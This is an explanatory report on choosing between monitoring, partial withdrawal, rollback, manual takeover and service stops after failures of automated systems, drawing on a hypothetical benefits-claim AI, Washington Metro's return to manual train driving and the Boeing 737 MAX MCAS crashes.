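# When to withdraw a deployed AI system to human operation after an incident

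## What does it mean to withdraw an automated system to human operation?

Withdrawing an automated system to human operation means taking it off a task after an incident and having people do the task instead. Railways and airlines have faced this choice for decades, and it now arises wherever AI systems have taken over work from employees. Withdrawal can reduce harm by stopping a faulty system from making more bad decisions, but it can also increase harm because the people who take over make their own mistakes, work more slowly and may be out of practice. The operator also has other options.

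A public agency receives 1,000 claims a day for a housing benefit. An AI system reads each application, looks up the applicant's income and approves or refuses the claim. About 80 of the day's applicants earn weekly wages. One month the system starts to overstate income for some of them and refuses 40 eligible people a day. An advice charity spots the pattern after fifteen working days, by which time the system has wrongly refused 600 households. Nobody yet knows why the incomes are wrong. The agency still employs twelve caseworkers, who can each decide about twenty claims a day by hand.

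These refusals are an incident, meaning an event in which an automated system caused harm or came close to causing it. Official definitions tend to be narrower. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, limits "AI incident" to events that led to actual harm and classes near misses as "AI hazards". *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of the legal duties that protect fundamental rights. If a caseworker had caught the refusals before the letters went out, the event would have been a hazard in the OECD's terms. This report counts near misses as incidents because the agency would still have had the same decision to make about the system.

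### Five responses to one failure

The agency can leave the system on and monitor it more closely, for example by having two caseworkers reread forty refusals a day. They have to check whether the decisions are right, because the system kept running throughout the incident. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), a framework for financial firms, calls this kind of failure silent degradation. The model still answers promptly and in the expected format, but its answers get worse, and monitoring for outages doesn't detect the problem. Shelby recommends setting in advance the level of error at which the service counts as failed. Without such a level, closer monitoring would give the agency a more accurate count of wrong refusals but no set point at which to act.

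In a partial withdrawal, people take over for some functions, places, users or conditions, and the system keeps the rest. The agency could send every claim from a weekly earner to a caseworker, which would mean 80 claims and enough work for four people. This works only if the fault affects no one else. If it also affects people with two jobs, the system will still be handling their claims.

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early proposal for developers of large AI models, lists many ways to narrow what a system does, such as blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, removing a capability, or forbidding high-stakes uses. Most of these only restrict the system. A restriction becomes a partial withdrawal when a person takes over the work the system has stopped doing. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) recommends acting on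 the smallest possible unit, such as by cutting off a single outside data source, and warns that operators who cannot locate a fault tend to suspend the whole system.

A rollback replaces the current version of the system with an earlier one, and the task stays automated. In *Statement 36* of its technical standard for AI, the Australian government tells agencies to be able to return to the "last stable version". The return should be automatic for critical failures that the agency has defined beforehand, while people analyse any other failure and decide what to do. A rollback fixes faults introduced by the new version. Going back will probably end the benefit agency's trouble if it began with last month's update. But if it began when the payroll database that supplies the incomes changed its format, the old version will read the same wrong figures and refuse the same forty people. *Deployment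 Corrections* extends its option of taking a model off the market to earlier versions where it is unclear that going back would solve the problem. The cause can be hard to identify because, as the Japan AI Safety Institute points out, an operator who sees only inputs and outputs can hardly tell contaminated reference data from a faulty external service or an error of the model's own.

A full withdrawal puts the whole task into manual operation, which means people do it themselves, though simpler automatic protections may still be working. All 1,000 of the day's claims go to the twelve caseworkers, who can decide 240. The other 760 join a queue, which grows by another 760 the next day.

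In a service stop, neither the system nor people carry out the activity. The agency would issue no wrong refusals, but it would also pay no new housing benefit. *Deployment Corrections* mentions two well-known stops: Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, a language model for science, after three days. No employee took over writing Tay's posts. Hardly anyone had come to depend on either system in so short a time, whereas people do depend on a housing benefit.

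| Response | Who decides the next day's 1,000 claims | Caseworkers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave on with closer monitoring | The system | 2, to reread refusals |
| Partial withdrawal | The system 920, people 80 | 4 |
| Rollback | The earlier version | None |
| Withdrawal to manual operation | People | 50 |
| Service stop | Nobody | None |

### Why the responses get confused

All of these except monitoring begin when somebody stops the current version from deciding some or all of the claims. They differ in what replaces it, and an announcement that a system is "offline" leaves that out.

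The terms in use add to the confusion. In the EU AI Act, "withdrawal" means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" means returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Switching off the benefit system would therefore be closer to a recall, but neither term covers who decides the claims afterwards. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to real incidents, has a category called "System & Feature Restrictions" for withdrawing or disabling a system or feature. Its example is OpenAI changing how ChatGPT answers questions about personal challenges and adding reminders to take breaks. ChatGPT stayed in use, so a count of responses in this category can't show how often people took over the work.

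Withdrawal differs from permanent retirement because it leaves open whether the system will return to service. The Australian standard covers permanent retirement under a separate heading, *Decommission*.

The same event can also be one response for an AI developer and another for its customers. Many organisations rent their AI from a developer. In one scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a developer removes all access to a dangerous model and helps its safety-critical customers to fall back on "less capable systems and/or human operators". For the developer, this is a service stop. A customer that moves to an older model has in effect rolled back, and one that calls in staff has withdrawn to human operation, perhaps overnight and without an incident of its own. The benefit agency would be in that position if its supplier switched the model off.

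### Why a withdrawal needs skilled people

Withdrawing a claims system to human operation requires enough people who can decide claims to be available that day. Restoring an earlier version of the software requires fewer of them, because that version can handle 1,000 claims on its first morning back, as it did the month before. Engineers have to restore and test it, and somebody should check that it applies the current benefit rates, but none of them needs to be good at deciding claims.

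Shelby sorts a firm's AI dependencies by what could replace them. A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider in reasonable time, degradable if the service could revert to a manual process or a simple set of rules, and irreducible if there is no workable fallback. An operator can fully withdraw the system to human operation only if the dependency is degradable and the fallback is manual. If the dependency is irreducible, the operator can leave the system on, perhaps with tighter limits, or stop the service.

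A firm's register entry does not settle which kind of fallback it has. Shelby writes, "A fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control." The human path needs staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise it often enough. One of the paper's worked examples is a bank's customer-service assistant with a staffed contact centre behind it. This works while the centre can absorb the calls, but if the assistant does well, the bank may trim the centre to save money and lose the fallback without anyone having decided to abolish it. The example is stylised, and the paper has no data on how often real fallbacks lack the resources to work. But the benefit agency shows how easily this could happen. Its emergency plan may well read "caseworkers take over", but it has twelve caseworkers and needs fifty.

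### The part that does the work and the part that prevents harm

Many automated systems have two parts that an operator can switch off separately. One performs the task. The other is the protection layer, which prevents dangerous states regardless of what the first part does. In a chemical plant, a controller holds the temperature where it should be, and a separate relief valve opens if the pressure climbs too high. (The EU AI Act's term "safety component" does not draw this line. It takes in parts that fulfil a safety function and also any part whose failure endangers people or property, so a train's automatic driving could qualify as well as its emergency brake.)

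Suppose the benefit system has the same structure. A model proposes to approve or refuse each claim, and fixed rules compare the proposal with the applicant's recorded income and block payment to anyone over the limit. Both take the income from the payroll database, which overstates it for people paid weekly. The agency withdraws the model, and its caseworkers check payslips and approve the weekly earners. But the rules still use the inflated figure and block the payments, so the agency has paid for a withdrawal that didn't fix the fault.

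It could also make the opposite mistake and switch off everything, including the rules, when only the model was at fault. If a caseworker then approved a payment to someone over the limit, nothing would catch it.

Engineers have studied this two-part design closely because it promises to let them change the first part without proving the whole system safe again. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, model it as a "generator" that proposes actions and a gate that admits or rejects them, with a safe fallback after a rejection. They prove that an upper limit on the probability of a safety violation stays the same whatever generator is used, even a hostile one. The two conditions most relevant here are that no proposal reaches the machinery except through the gate, and that the gate works from a set of permitted actions that, with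 high probability, contains no unsafe one. This result helps anyone who updates models often, but it also limits what a withdrawal can achieve. Because the limit depends on the gate and the fallback, replacing the model with a person doesn't lower it or fix a weak gate, though actual harm may still fall if people make fewer bad proposals than the model did.

Manual operation can hide a weakness in a safety gate. Wan and colleagues describe a gate that tests each proposal on its own and wrongly admits 5% of unsafe ones. A planning program tries again after a rejection. If it makes ten unsafe proposals and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty proposals, it is about 92%. A person who makes one unsafe proposal and accepts the answer has only a 5% chance of getting it through. The gate would therefore look sound during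 manual operation, but the problem would return when the program resumed.

### Takeovers last seconds, withdrawals last weeks or years

Much of the research on handing control back to people concerns handovers far shorter than a withdrawal. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to resume. It defines takeover time as the interval between that request and the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually detect as a small turn of the steering wheel or a press on the brake pedal. One analysis it cites, of 520 cases from the literature, found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with means in individual studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers need much more time than these averages.

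In such an emergency takeover, the driver is already in the seat. The car alerts the driver because it has met a condition outside its design limits, and automation may resume a few minutes later. The outcome depends on whether the driver's attention returns in time. A withdrawal begins when the operator decides on it after an incident, and it lasts for weeks or years. The Washington Metro kept its trains under manual driving for fifteen years. The outcome of a withdrawal depends on how many people are available, how well they know the work, how tired they get and how much ability they have lost through lack of practice (skill decay). A fast average takeover time is therefore not evidence that a withdrawal would go well. An emergency takeover can lead to a withdrawal, as when a pilot takes over from a faulty automatic function in flight and the airline then stops using that function across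 its fleet.

### What the decision turns on

Six facts bear on which response would do the least harm.

1. What failed: in the agency's case the model, the rules that check it, or the payroll data that both of them read.
2. Whether it can recur: the same refusals may come every day until somebody changes something, or they may have needed a rare combination of circumstances.
3. How harmful it is: a wrong refusal can cost a household its rent money, and a later correction may not undo an eviction.
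4. Who would take over: the agency has to consider the caseworkers it has now, with the error rate they would have now.
5. How much they can handle: twelve caseworkers can decide 240 of the day's 1,000 claims.
6. What users would do meanwhile: applicants left without a decision might wait, borrow, apply again or give up.

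## What happened when Washington's Metro went back to manual train driving?

Engineers designed Washington's Metro subway in the early 1970s so that trains would largely drive themselves while a driver in each cab watched the console and the track. On June 22, 2009, one train ran into the back of another near Fort Totten station, and nine people died. The Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs Metro, then told its drivers to drive every train by hand. Apart from a partial return to automatic driving on one line, they did so until December 2024.

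Metro stopped using automatic driving but left the protection layer on. On the day of the collision, the protection layer had sent the wrong instructions and the driving software had followed them. Returning to manual driving may therefore have added drivers' errors without removing the fault. Metro's records allow a partial check of this.

### The three parts of automatic train control

The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains how Metro's automatic train control works. It has three parts:

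- Automatic train protection keeps trains apart. Equipment beside the track detects which stretches hold a train and sends each following train a maximum speed, which is zero if it has to stop.
- Automatic train operation does the driving. It starts the train, keeps it within the permitted speed and stops it at the right point along the platform.
- Automatic train supervision looks after routes and the timetable, for example by changing a train's running speed to keep it on schedule.

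In automatic mode the driver only monitors. In the manual mode that Metro adopted after the collision, the driver accelerates and brakes, but train protection still sets the maximum speed and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds it. WMATA's *Rail Operations and Safety Update* (2024), a presentation to its board, describes train protection as the "same exact system" in automatic and manual driving. Another mode also cuts out train protection, but Metro uses it only when equipment has failed.

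In practice, a driver in manual mode can move a train at just under 15 mph when its speed command is zero, whereas the driving software doesn't move it at all.

### How train protection lost a train

Metro's main line has about 3,000 track circuits, each covering one stretch of rail. A transmitter at one end sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other. If the signal arrives, the system treats the stretch as empty. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal, so the receiver gets nothing and the system treats the stretch as occupied. A broken cable would also block the signal, and trains would stop unnecessarily. The dangerous fault is a signal that reaches the receiver without going through the rails, because the system could then treat an occupied stretch as empty.

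North of Fort Totten, an amplifier in the transmitter produced unwanted pulses (parasitic oscillation). The pulses leaked through the metal equipment rack into the receiver, which registered them as the proper signal. The system then treated that stretch of track as empty even when a train was standing on it.

The trouble became serious on June 17, five days before the collision, when a crew replaced a part that connects the equipment to the rails. To get the circuit working, they raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. From that morning, the circuit missed almost every train that crossed it. In the NTSB's later tests, the pulses prevented the circuit from detecting trains at 55% power, but not at 30% or 60%.

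Trains kept running despite the fault. The system sends no speed command to a train it cannot detect, and the equipment on board treats a missing command as zero. Each train therefore began to slow down when it entered the faulty stretch, but it was still rolling when it reached the next one, where the system detected it and sent it a command to speed up again. The NTSB found no record of any driver reporting the loss of speed commands in the faulty stretch.

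Metro had several chances to notice the fault. The circuit flickered between "occupied" and "vacant" with no train near it, and the crew reported this. The maintenance centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it before the collision. The control centre's software raised an alarm each time the circuit gave a false reading, but it produced about 8,000 such alarms a week across the system. Metro had classed them as minor, so the software cleared them after a minute if nobody responded.

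Metro also had a test that would have found the fault. In June 2005 a circuit near Rosslyn station, with equipment from the same manufacturer, failed to detect two stopped trains in succession. Metro's engineers then developed a test in which technicians simulate a train in the middle of the circuit as well as at one end. None of the technicians the NTSB interviewed after the Fort Totten collision knew about it. When investigators ran the test at Fort Totten, the circuit detected the simulated train at the transmitter's end but not in the middle.

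### Why one train stopped inside the faulty stretch

On the afternoon of June 22, train 214 was following another train closely towards Fort Totten. Its driver was operating it by hand, against Metro's rule that trains carrying passengers should run automatically. The automatic system would have stopped his six-car train at the six-car marker, but he preferred to pull forward to the eight-car marker at the end of the platform, to be certain the whole train was inside the station before the doors opened. Metro had taken him out of service three times in August 2008 for doing this. After the collision, it made the eight-car marker the stopping point for all trains.

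Because of the congestion ahead, the operator of train 214 entered the faulty circuit at about 25 mph, although the system allowed 45 mph. His speed command dropped to zero, as it had for the trains before him, but his train was too slow to roll out at the far end. The circuit was 738 feet long and a six-car train is about 450 feet long, so the whole train stopped inside the circuit, where the system could no longer detect it.

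Train 112, behind train 214, was in automatic mode and had stopped correctly while the system could still detect part of the train ahead. At 4:57:20 p.m. its speed command changed from zero to 55 mph and it began to accelerate. Its driver had just told the passengers there was a train ahead and that they would be moving shortly, so the restart would have seemed normal. Less than a minute later train 112 hit train 214 at about 49 mph. Train 112's driver and eight of its passengers died, and 52 people went to hospital.

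Manual driving helps to explain where train 214 stopped, but it didn't cause the loss of detection. The NTSB points out that the circuit was failing to detect both manually and automatically driven trains, and that congestion could also have caused an automatic train to enter it slowly. Any train that stopped in that stretch was at risk.

### What could a driver have prevented?

If the driver of train 112 had been operating it by hand, the train protection system would still have shown 55 mph on the console. The only extra safeguard would have been the driver's view of the track ahead, which was limited by a curve.

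Investigators measured how far away a driver could see the stopped train by placing a similar train where train 214 had stood and approaching it at the same time of day. Part of the train was visible from about 1,180 feet away, and all of it, including both red tail lights, from 470 feet. In the NTSB's simulation, train 112 would still have hit the other train at about 24 mph if the emergency brake had been on at the moment of full view, and at about 44 mph after a three-second delay. The driver pressed the emergency brake, but the NTSB concluded that there was too little time to avoid a collision after the train came into full view.

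That conclusion leaves out the earlier, partial view. A rough calculation from the two simulated impacts, assuming steady braking, gives a speed of about 55 mph and a stopping distance of a little under 600 feet. A driver who first glimpsed the train at 1,180 feet would have had about seven seconds to recognise that it was stopped and start braking. This is possible, but difficult for someone who can see only part of a train on a curve and whose console permits full speed. Drivers in congested traffic often have another train in sight, and it is usually moving.

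The Rosslyn incidents show that drivers can sometimes catch this fault while monitoring a train in automatic mode. Two drivers there each saw a stopped train ahead and braked by hand. By their own estimates, one stopped about 50 feet short and the other about 20 feet short.

Manual driving would have helped most by slowing trains down. At 25 mph, the speed of train 214, the same braking rate would stop a train in little more than 100 feet, so a cautious driver in train 112 would probably have stopped in time. But slower trains are also more likely to stop inside a faulty circuit, as train 214 did. Slower driving was probably still worthwhile in the weeks after the collision, when Metro did not know how many other circuits could fail to detect a train, but the case for it depended on how long that uncertainty lasted.

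### Repairing the part that had failed

Metro ordered manual driving until it could be sure that automatic train control was reliable. It could make the change at once because every train already had a driver, who drove by hand in the yards and in bad weather. The benefit agency has no comparable group of caseworkers who could take over.

Metro also addressed train detection itself. Around the accident site it set up an absolute block, a section of track that no train may enter until an employee confirms that the previous one has left. The employee's check replaced the faulty circuit. Engineers also wrote a test for parasitic oscillation, and by the end of December 2009 technicians had tested 1,482 circuits, about half of the total. They found the Fort Totten type of oscillation in 82. In eight of these it was strong enough for Metro to require a correction, which technicians could make by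 adjusting the transmitter's power.

Metro later replaced the suspect circuits, gradually reducing the danger that manual driving was meant to guard against. The Federal Transit Administration, the US agency then overseeing Metro's safety, described manual driving as an "extra safety precaution" in its *Stop Signal Overrun Investigation* (2016) and noted that it gives drivers more opportunity for error.

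### Red signals during the manual years

The agency was investigating trains that had passed red signals. It counted 68 of these stop-signal overruns between January 2012 and July 2016: 17 in 2012, 11 in 2013, 14 in 2014, 16 in 2015 and 10 in the first seven months of 2016.

A red signal usually protects a junction, where there may be another train or a switch set for a different route. When a train approaches a red signal, train protection sends it a speed command of zero, and in automatic mode the train stops. In manual mode, a driver who missed the signal could carry on at just under 15 mph without the brakes coming on. The withdrawal had therefore moved responsibility for stopping at red signals at low speed from the software to the driver.

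None of the 68 overruns led to a collision between trains, but in four cases trains came within 500 feet of each other. In three cases between October 2015 and July 2016, a train or maintenance vehicle came within seconds of hitting a passenger train or people working on the track. Eight overruns damaged switches.

The Federal Transit Administration identified three main causes, and an overrun could have more than one:

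- In 30% of cases the driver did not know the line or yard well enough. Twelve of these involved drivers with less than a year's experience.
- In 34% the driver was inattentive or confused when leaving a station or terminal, or when moving with a speed command of zero.
- In 36% there was poor communication with the control centre or others directing the train, such as radio messages that were hard to hear or that nobody repeated back properly.

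For 16 of the overruns Metro's records were too thin to establish a cause.

Automatic driving might have prevented at most 45 of the 68 overruns. Going by the locations in the agency's list, 22 happened in rail yards, where drivers had always driven by hand. Another, in March 2016, involved a train in automatic mode on a pocket track, a short track between the main lines where trains wait or turn back. Some of the remaining 45 happened during unusual movements for which Metro would have used manual driving anyway. The agency's count begins in 2012, three years after the 2009 decision to return to manual driving, so it cannot show whether overruns became more common when drivers took over.

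The explanation for the red-signal overruns is stronger than the statistics. Passing a red signal at low speed requires someone to move a train against a zero-speed command, which automatic driving almost never does. In *Required Actions to Address Findings from Stop Signal Overrun Investigation* (2016), the Federal Transit Administration found that Metro lacked sufficient protection against such movements and ordered eleven actions. Most concerned training, signs, radio discipline and supervision, but one required Metro to analyse the hazards of a "positive stop", a technical change that would keep trains from moving on a zero-speed command without permission. This change would have added the missing protection while leaving drivers in charge.

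Metro's red-signal overruns continued, with another 42 between January 2021 and May 2025. That is about 0.8 a month, down from 1.2 in the earlier period, but the fall is weak evidence about drivers' performance unless both counts cover the same yards and maintenance vehicles. According to WMATA's *Rail Safety Program Updates*, presented to its board in February 2024, trains in passenger service had passed seven red signals in the previous twelve months, more than in earlier years, and two of these overruns came within three days.

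According to the same presentation, three drivers returned from long absences and drove trains after their certificates had lapsed. They had done their refresher training, but nobody had checked the certificates. During a withdrawal, such checks help keep passengers safe.

Metro also tried to make manual driving more reliable. In August 2024 it introduced "point and call", a method common in Japan in which drivers point at a signal and say aloud what they are about to do. WMATA said the method reduces errors by about 85%, but its presentation cites no trial on Metro's own trains to support the figure.

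### Why reinstatement took so long

Metro tried to bring back automatic driving well before 2024. By August 2016 it had replaced enough track circuits to restore automatic driving on the Red Line for eight-car trains at peak hours, and it hoped to extend this to other lines in 2017 and 2018. Those plans failed, and the Red Line returned to manual driving. In February 2024 Metro expected to restart automatic driving on the Red Line that July, but it did so five months late.

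Metro eventually returned to automation in stages. Automatic door opening resumed on the Red Line in December 2023 and across the whole system in July 2024. By September, the doors had opened automatically more than two million times without a safety problem, according to WMATA. Metro had also replaced its "Gen2" track circuits, the generation in use at Fort Totten in 2009, and aligned its maintenance procedures with the manufacturer's. For automatic driving, it had adjusted the marker coils, devices on the track used to calculate a train's distance from its stopping point.

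Drivers had to qualify again, this time to monitor automatic driving. They spent a day in the classroom working through scenarios such as changing between modes and dealing with faults in the automatic system. After four hours in a simulator, they had to score 100% in an assessment of eight skills. By April 2025, all 206 active drivers on the Red Line and 158 of the 162 on the Green Line had qualified.

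The plan made automatic driving the normal mode, with partial withdrawals to manual driving already defined for situations that the software handles badly. Drivers have to take over where people are working on the track, and they ask the control centre for permission to switch back at the next station after the work zone. The plan also allowed manual driving in severe weather, on slippery rails, in pocket tracks, on sections where trains in both directions share one track, and in other hazardous conditions.

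An earlier accident shows why the weather is on that list. On January 6, 1996, during a snowstorm, a Red Line train in automatic mode ran past the platform at Shady Grove station and hit an empty train parked beyond it. The driver died. Metro's rule at the time required automatic driving in all weather, including conditions it could not cope with. Steel wheels grip snowy rails poorly, and a driver who can see the snow can brake earlier than usual, but the rule did not let drivers do so. By contrast, Metro gave up automatic driving in all conditions after 2009 because of a fault elsewhere.

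### How the Red Line performed after its return

Automatic driving resumed on the Red Line on December 15, 2024, while the other lines stayed manual for a few more months. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), presented to its board that April, compares automatic and manual driving on two kinds of error.

The first is the station overrun, in which a train stops past its marker at the platform. Under Metro's policy, the train then skips the station, and passengers for that station have to travel back. The last period covers only three weeks, so the table includes weekly rates.

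| Period | Red Line, automatic | Per week | Manual, system-wide | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 15 – Jan 15 | 84 | 18.4 | 24 | 5.3 |
| Jan 16 – Feb 15 | 69 | 15.6 | 24 | 5.4 |
| Feb 16 – Mar 15 | 46 | 11.5 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Mar 16 – Apr 5 | 13 | 4.3 | 17 | 5.7 |

At first the automatic trains on one line had far more overruns than all the manual trains together. By the last period they had fewer, but they also made far fewer stops. The Red Line had made 674,249 automatic stops by April 5, and Metro as a whole makes about 1.15 million stops a month. If stops were spread evenly over time, automatic trains in the last period overran about once in 10,000 stops, roughly four times the manual rate of about once in 40,000. The gap had been much wider in December.

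One fault accounted for 46 of the Red Line's overruns, all at Judiciary Square station. Metro's newest cars, the 7000 series, were detecting a marker coil that wasn't there, and testing with the manufacturer began only in April. In the meantime, Metro set up a working group on overruns, clarified when drivers should press the button that stops an automatic train, and started disabling a function that cancels station stops. The figures do not show how much each measure helped.

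Testing before the launch was too limited to reveal the problem. By September 2024 Metro had made just over 3,500 automatic test stops and required 98% of them to be accurate. At the rate later recorded on the Red Line, that many stops would produce about one overrun, and the 98% standard would have allowed about 70.

Passing a red signal is the second and more dangerous kind of error. The Red Line had no such overruns after December 15, and the manual lines had three. WMATA lists this first among the safety benefits of automatic driving, but three events are very weak evidence. If the Red Line has a quarter of Metro's traffic and the driving mode makes no difference, each overrun has a 75% chance of happening on another line, and the chance that all three do is 0.75³, or about 42%. If the Red Line's share is closer to the 16% that its automatic stops suggest, the chance is about 59%.

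If a quarter of the 42 red-signal overruns from January 2021 to May 2025 happened on the Red Line, it had about one every five months. At that rate, the line would have to go roughly fifteen months without an overrun before luck became an unlikely explanation, with a chance of about 5%. Until the record is that long, the better reason to expect fewer overruns is that the software stops the train at a zero command.

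Automatic driving also cut a trip along the whole Red Line from 70 minutes to 66, and Metro expected to save about $7 million in the 2026 financial year by running all lines automatically at their design speed.

### The dispute with the safety commission

Metro planned to extend automatic driving to the Green Line on April 13, 2025. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, the independent body that oversees Metro, declined to agree. The presentation from that month records the refusal but not the commission's reasons, though it includes long arguments about station overruns and the safety of track workers.

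Metro argued that overruns are not really safety events. The Federal Transit Administration does not require reports of them, although the commission wants an email about each one. Two transit agencies that Metro compared itself with do not track overruns as safety events, and their trains stop correctly 99.98% of the time, against 99.97% for the Red Line. Metro also pointed out that the fault at Judiciary Square was unrelated to train protection.

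This is right about the ordinary case, in which a train goes a few feet too far, keeps its doors shut and continues to the next station, but it is weaker as a general rule. In 1996, an automatic train overran a platform, and the accident was fatal because the rails were slippery and another train stood beyond the station. Metro's 2024 plan allowed for manual driving on slippery rails, which makes a repeat less likely. But a sudden rise in overruns still shows that the driving software is getting something wrong, and the commission had good reason to want the cause found before Metro extended the software to another line.

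Metro argued that track workers' safety depends on procedures that the workers and the control centre carry out, whether trains are driven manually or automatically. That is true of the main safeguards. But Metro's plan also requires drivers to switch to manual mode before they reach a work zone, and a driver could forget, which could not happen if trains were always driven manually.

The refusal delayed automatic driving on the Green Line by weeks. Metro moved the launch to May, together with the Yellow Line's, and automatic driving was back on every line by June 2025.

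Metro was still using automatic driving in October 2026, when *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, described its plans to go further. In April 2026, Metro's board had backed a plan costing nearly $1 billion to upgrade the Red Line, with barriers to keep passengers off the tracks. Trains there could run with nobody in the cab as early as 2033. WMATA's chief executive, Randy Clarke, told the Associated Press that the problem at Fort Totten had nothing to do with the automatic driving that Metro has since restored, but that the crash had "paralyzed" its automation plans for many years.

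## What does aviation show about relying on pilots when automation fails?

Metro's drivers knew in advance that they would be driving by hand, and train protection stayed on while they did. Airline pilots often have neither advantage. When automation fails in flight, they may have only seconds to take over, and the same fault can disable protections or controls they need.

Two accidents show how relying on pilots can go wrong when automation fails. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the nose down by mistake, and the US regulator relied on pilots to switch the software off until Boeing had redesigned it. On Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying over the Atlantic at night, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected.

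### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some steep nose-up manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, if the angle between it and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) gets too large. When the measured angle passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

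MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, so a fault in that sensor could set it off in normal flight. It ran only when the autopilot was off and the pilots had retracted the flaps, the wing panels that add lift at take-off. Each activation lasted up to about nine seconds. Pilots could reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go.

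Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to activate more than 20 times, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

### Why the MAX kept flying

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, left the MAX in service. On November 7 it issued an emergency directive in which it told pilots to use the existing "runaway stabilizer" procedure if the stabiliser moved by itself and they noticed any of nine other signs, such as speed displays that didn't match. The main step is to flip two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. This stops MCAS but also disables the pilots' electric trim, so pilots must then move the stabiliser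 by turning a wheel by hand.

The directive did not mention MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft because it was not in any pilot's manual and might confuse crews in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that this omission left pilots without an adequate idea of what the software did. She also said the signs of an MCAS fault differed from those of a runaway stabiliser, which made the fault slower to diagnose. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive.

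Boeing already had reason to doubt that pilots would react in time. FAA guidance allows pilots four seconds to recognise and respond to a runaway stabiliser. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

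### The FAA's risk estimate

On December 3, 2018, the FAA estimated that if Boeing never changed MCAS and pilots had only the directive to rely on, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life, or about one every two years, with over 2,900 deaths. The estimate assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) describes the assumption as 99 crews in 100 responding correctly within ten seconds while alarms were going off.

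The FAA had decided that Boeing must redesign the MCAS software, and it expected the new version by July 2019. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) reported that when the estimate became public, the agency said it had used the analysis to validate its directive. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that pilots are part of the system and that the agency relies on them to do certain things.

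Under this defence, the relevant risk is that of another crash before July, which can be roughly estimated. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years come to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 240 MAXs were in service when Lion Air 610 crashed, and Boeing was delivering some 30 more a month, so the fleet would fly roughly 240 aircraft-years between the directive and July. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another crash in that time was about 1 in 40.

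That result depends heavily on the assumption about pilots. If one crew in ten failed, the chance would be more than 1 in 5. Experience so far also pointed to a higher risk. The MAX had been in service for 17 months before the Lion Air crash, with at most 240 aircraft, for a total of fewer than 340 aircraft-years. Either that crash had been very bad luck, or the directive needed to make such crashes nearly 30 times rarer.

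The FAA had few people who could have challenged the estimate. The US National Academies later reviewed the method and found that the agency had only one recognised expert in it and no formal training course, according to FLYING's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*.

### Why the Ethiopian Airlines crew could not recover

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, with 157 people on board. The captain had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX, and the first officer had 361 hours in total. Their airline had added the FAA's instructions to the flight manual.

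The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022) reconstructs the flight second by second. Just after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one stayed at about 15. The captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning that continued almost until the end of the flight. His displays showed the wrong speed and altitude. The autopilot engaged on his third attempt but disconnected about half a minute later. The crew had meanwhile retracted the flaps, as they would on any flight, and MCAS started.

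The stabiliser was then at 4.6 on a scale where 4 is neutral and lower numbers push the nose down.

| Time after MCAS first started | Event | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | The first activation ends | 2.1 |
| 14 seconds | The captain trims the nose up for two seconds | 2.3 |
| 22 seconds | MCAS starts again, and the captain trims against it for nine seconds | 2.3 |
| 38 seconds | The crew flips the cutout switches | 2.3 |
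| 3 min 11 s | With electric trim back on, the crew trims briefly | 2.3 |
| 3 min 21 s | MCAS starts again and runs for five seconds | 1.0 |

The first officer suggested the cutout switches, and they kept the stabiliser from moving when MCAS sent another nose-down command five seconds later. But the stabiliser was still far from the setting the aircraft needed, and the pilots no longer had electric trim to correct it.

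To hold the nose up, the pilots had to pull on their control columns with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms) for two and a half minutes. The nose rose when both pulled and dropped when only one did. They still climbed from about 1,500 to 6,200 feet above the airport.

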